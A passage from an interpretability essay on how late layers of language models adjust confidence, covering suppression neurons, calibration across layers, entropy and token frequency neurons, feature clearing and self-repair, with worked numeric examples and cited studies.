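The final stage of the four-stage scheme also has a new name. The preprint calls it "residual sharpening". The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls it "residual calibration", in which the model suppresses irrelevant features to finalise its output distribution. The abstract doesn't explain the change. The new name fits a rise in entropy as well as a fall, but it is also a stronger claim, since neither entropy nor a count of suppression neurons measures calibration.

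In the later version, the researchers also repeated blocks of three or five consecutive layers. Repeating a five-layer block from late in the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction further. This is better evidence for sharpening than the entropy curves, because it comes from an intervention. But a five-layer block is about a fifth of a 24-layer model, and it contains attention heads and many prediction neurons as well as suppression neurons.

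Lad and colleagues report that repetition also improved benchmark performance, but their appendix gives results only for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Accuracy on this test depends on how the model ranks the endings, so a higher score does not show better calibration. A narrower experiment would double the activations of only the suppression neurons in the last few layers, then measure entropy and calibration.

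The clearest causal example of a suppression group suggests flattening. When Shilov and colleagues removed the two "fraction" neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability shared by words other than " fractions" fell from 79% to 26% in the text they used. The two neurons therefore almost certainly make that prediction less certain. Such groups often lower the probability of a wrong leading candidate, whereas sharpening would mean lowering the probability of weaker ones.

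Late changes don't always help, though. Lad and colleagues cite earlier findings that some models switch from predicting a correct token to an incorrect one in their final layers, and that removing or simplifying these layers can improve performance.

### Correcting overconfidence

More direct evidence about calibration comes from Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and used the logit lens to read off an answer and its probability after every layer. They then sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

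ECE = the sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers half the questions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125.

In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, accuracy started to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers while accuracy barely changed. The model first settles on an answer, then becomes overconfident in it, and then becomes less so. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The pattern was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose more gradually, which made changes in calibration harder to separate from changes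 in the answers.

The timing fits suppression neurons well, since Phi-2 is one of the models where they are most common in the final layers. But Joshi and colleagues did not test individual neurons, so the only evidence for a link is that the effect and the neurons appear at similar depths. The logit lens may also distort the comparison between layers.

They did try an intervention on the residual stream. For each of the last three layers of Phi-2, they subtracted the stream before the layer from the stream after it, scaled the result to length 1, and averaged the three vectors. Adding a small multiple of this average to the stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A vector derived from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, the vectors did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2.

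This result suggests that making the same change for every question can correct some of the overconfidence. Neurons that act on particular classes of words may still play a part, though, because the test always uses the same few answer letters, and a neuron that lowered those letters would look like a general confidence control. A comparison with a random vector of the same length would also help, because almost any added vector lengthens the residual stream, and the final layer norm then shrinks the existing logits.

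### Two other ways to change confidence

Entropy neurons act through the final layer norm. These neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues named, have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues trace this to the unembedding, which in GPT-2 small maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the layer norm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

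Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0 and no other token matters, which gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron increases the divisor by 25%, the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident. If the vector the neuron adds is perpendicular to the stream, it has to be about three-quarters as long as the stream to have this effect, which helps explain why these neurons have such large weights.

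Stolfo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model can predict the second copy with high confidence by copying the first. When they prevented one entropy neuron in the last layer from rising above its average activation in the first copy, the entropy of predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident during repetition. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

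Skew and kurtosis can't identify entropy neurons, because both measure only the shape of a neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary, not its size. If an entropy neuron's small direct effect has an ordinary bell shape, the neuron falls below the kurtosis cut-off. If a few tokens stand out, the classifier could label it a prediction or suppression neuron even though the effect is too small to matter. Stolfo and colleagues instead look for last-layer neurons with large output weights and unusually low variance in their direct effect across the vocabulary.

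Token frequency neurons change a model's confidence by changing the logits directly. When a model has little evidence about the next token, a sensible default is to give each token a probability proportional to its frequency in text. A token frequency neuron moves the prediction towards or away from that default by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If the neuron adds 0.1 to the logit for each unit of natural log frequency, a token 1,000 times as common as another gains 0.69 logits relative to it, which doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's.

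To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M at their average activation and measured the change in loss. They then undid only the part of the logit change along the frequency direction. For five selected neurons, this removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, so these neurons act largely through word frequency.

One of these neurons makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, yet it brings the model's predictions closer to the actual word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common words too often. The neuron performs a form of late suppression, but it acts on the whole vocabulary, so it is unlikely to have the high kurtosis of a neuron that suppresses only years or brackets.

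These two families make it less likely that suppression neurons exist to regulate confidence in general. An entropy neuron can do that without a separate neuron for each class of words. But it shrinks all differences between logits by the same factor, so unlike a suppression neuron, it can't lower the odds of a year against a place name while leaving the odds between two place names unchanged. If suppression neurons correct overconfidence, they therefore probably correct errors specific to a class, such as when the model gives years a probability of 60% in contexts where a year comes next 40% of the time.

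It is not clear which kind of neuron causes the late improvement that Joshi and colleagues measured. They removed the smallest 5% to 15% of the unembedding's singular values to limit the influence of directions that the unembedding shrinks almost to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. But this leaves the main effect of entropy neurons in place. The layer norm comes before the unembedding, so vectors in those directions still make the residual stream longer and shrink the logits. A better test would hold the layer norm's divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and check whether the calibration error still falls over the last three layers.

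### Clearing features

Later layers can use a feature such as "this passage is a biography" to predict the next word, and attention heads at later tokens can read it from the current position. Removing it in the middle of the network could therefore harm other predictions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, no attention head reads what the last feed-forward layer adds, because that output goes only to the final layer norm and the unembedding. This layer can remove any feature from the residual stream without affecting predictions at later tokens, so there is good reason to expect features to be removed there.

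In the last layers, a leftover feature matters only if it affects the logits or increases the norm of the residual stream. For example, a biography feature might keep raising the logits of years where a place has to come next. A neuron that removes this part of the feature lowers those logits, so its output weights look just like those of a neuron that corrects an overconfident prediction of a year.

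A clearing neuron should be active whenever the biography feature is present, even where the model gives years almost no probability, while a neuron that corrects overconfidence should be active only where years have a high probability. Gurnee and colleagues found that a suppression neuron for years is active far more often when the next token is a year. This fits correcting overconfidence better, although a clearing neuron could also show this pattern, because biographies contain more years than most texts.

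The evidence from whole layers is mixed. Many neurons in the last few layers of gated models write against a direction they read, as clearing would require. But Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly strengthen what is already in the stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. This suggests that cancellation is common, but if it happens throughout a network, it can't explain why suppression neurons are most numerous at the end.

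### Compensating for earlier changes

The idea that late layers compensate for earlier ones comes from experiments on self-repair, in which removing part of a model does less harm than its direct effect on the logits would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. Late feed-forward layers often lowered the logit of the model's top token, but lowered it less when the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer that promoted that token. Another attention layer also raised the token more than before, and for removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text too, but it was incomplete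 and varied greatly between tokens. The final layer norm made up for perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing the head usually shortened the residual stream vector and so enlarged the remaining logits. Some of the rest came from a few last-layer neurons that had been lowering the correct token and now lowered it less, which Rushing and Nanda tentatively connect with suppression neurons. These results don't show that repair is the purpose of late suppression, since models normally run with all their heads intact, although McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful. Self-repair may instead be a side effect of suppression that is useful for some other reason. Suppose a head raises a word's logit by 1, and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the response, so the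 logit falls by only 0.3, and the model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage.

Attention heads can respond in the same way. Rushing and Nanda cite the copy-suppression heads that McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. These heads lower the probability of words copied from earlier in the text, and they lower it less when researchers remove certain earlier heads.

### A prediction to correct

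The self-repair experiments show that some late suppression depends on what earlier layers have promoted, which may explain why it happens late. A neuron that lowers year tokens because earlier layers have promoted them too strongly needs a provisional prediction in the residual stream to act on. The logit lens shows little progress towards such a prediction in the first half of the network, so corrections would have to come late, whether they sharpen the prediction or make it less confident. Late corrections also have an advantage, since few or no later layers can change them.

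This explains why corrections come late, but not why they mostly lower a word's probability. A late neuron could just as well raise words that earlier layers had underrated. Joshi and colleagues found overconfidence shortly before the last layers, which would explain the downward corrections. An overconfident model gives its leading candidates too much probability, so correcting it means lowering their probabilities.

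Such overconfidence could arise from double counting. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of years by 1 after "born in", and another raises them by 1 in biographies. The total of 2 is right if the two cues are independent evidence, but it should be only 1 in texts where the second cue adds nothing to the first. The two neurons can't handle both cases with fixed output weights, but a later neuron could activate in the second case and subtract 1. Late suppression isn't the only solution, because the model could instead learn smaller promoting weights and a late neuron that adds the missing amount when the cues are independent.

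The structural explanation can be tested without retraining a model. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, predictions of words such as "the" form in much earlier layers than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. If suppression neurons appear once there is a prediction to correct, neurons that suppress function words should start to appear in earlier layers than neurons that suppress nouns or years. If both kinds appear only in the last few layers, their position probably depends more on closeness to the unembedding than on when the prediction forms.
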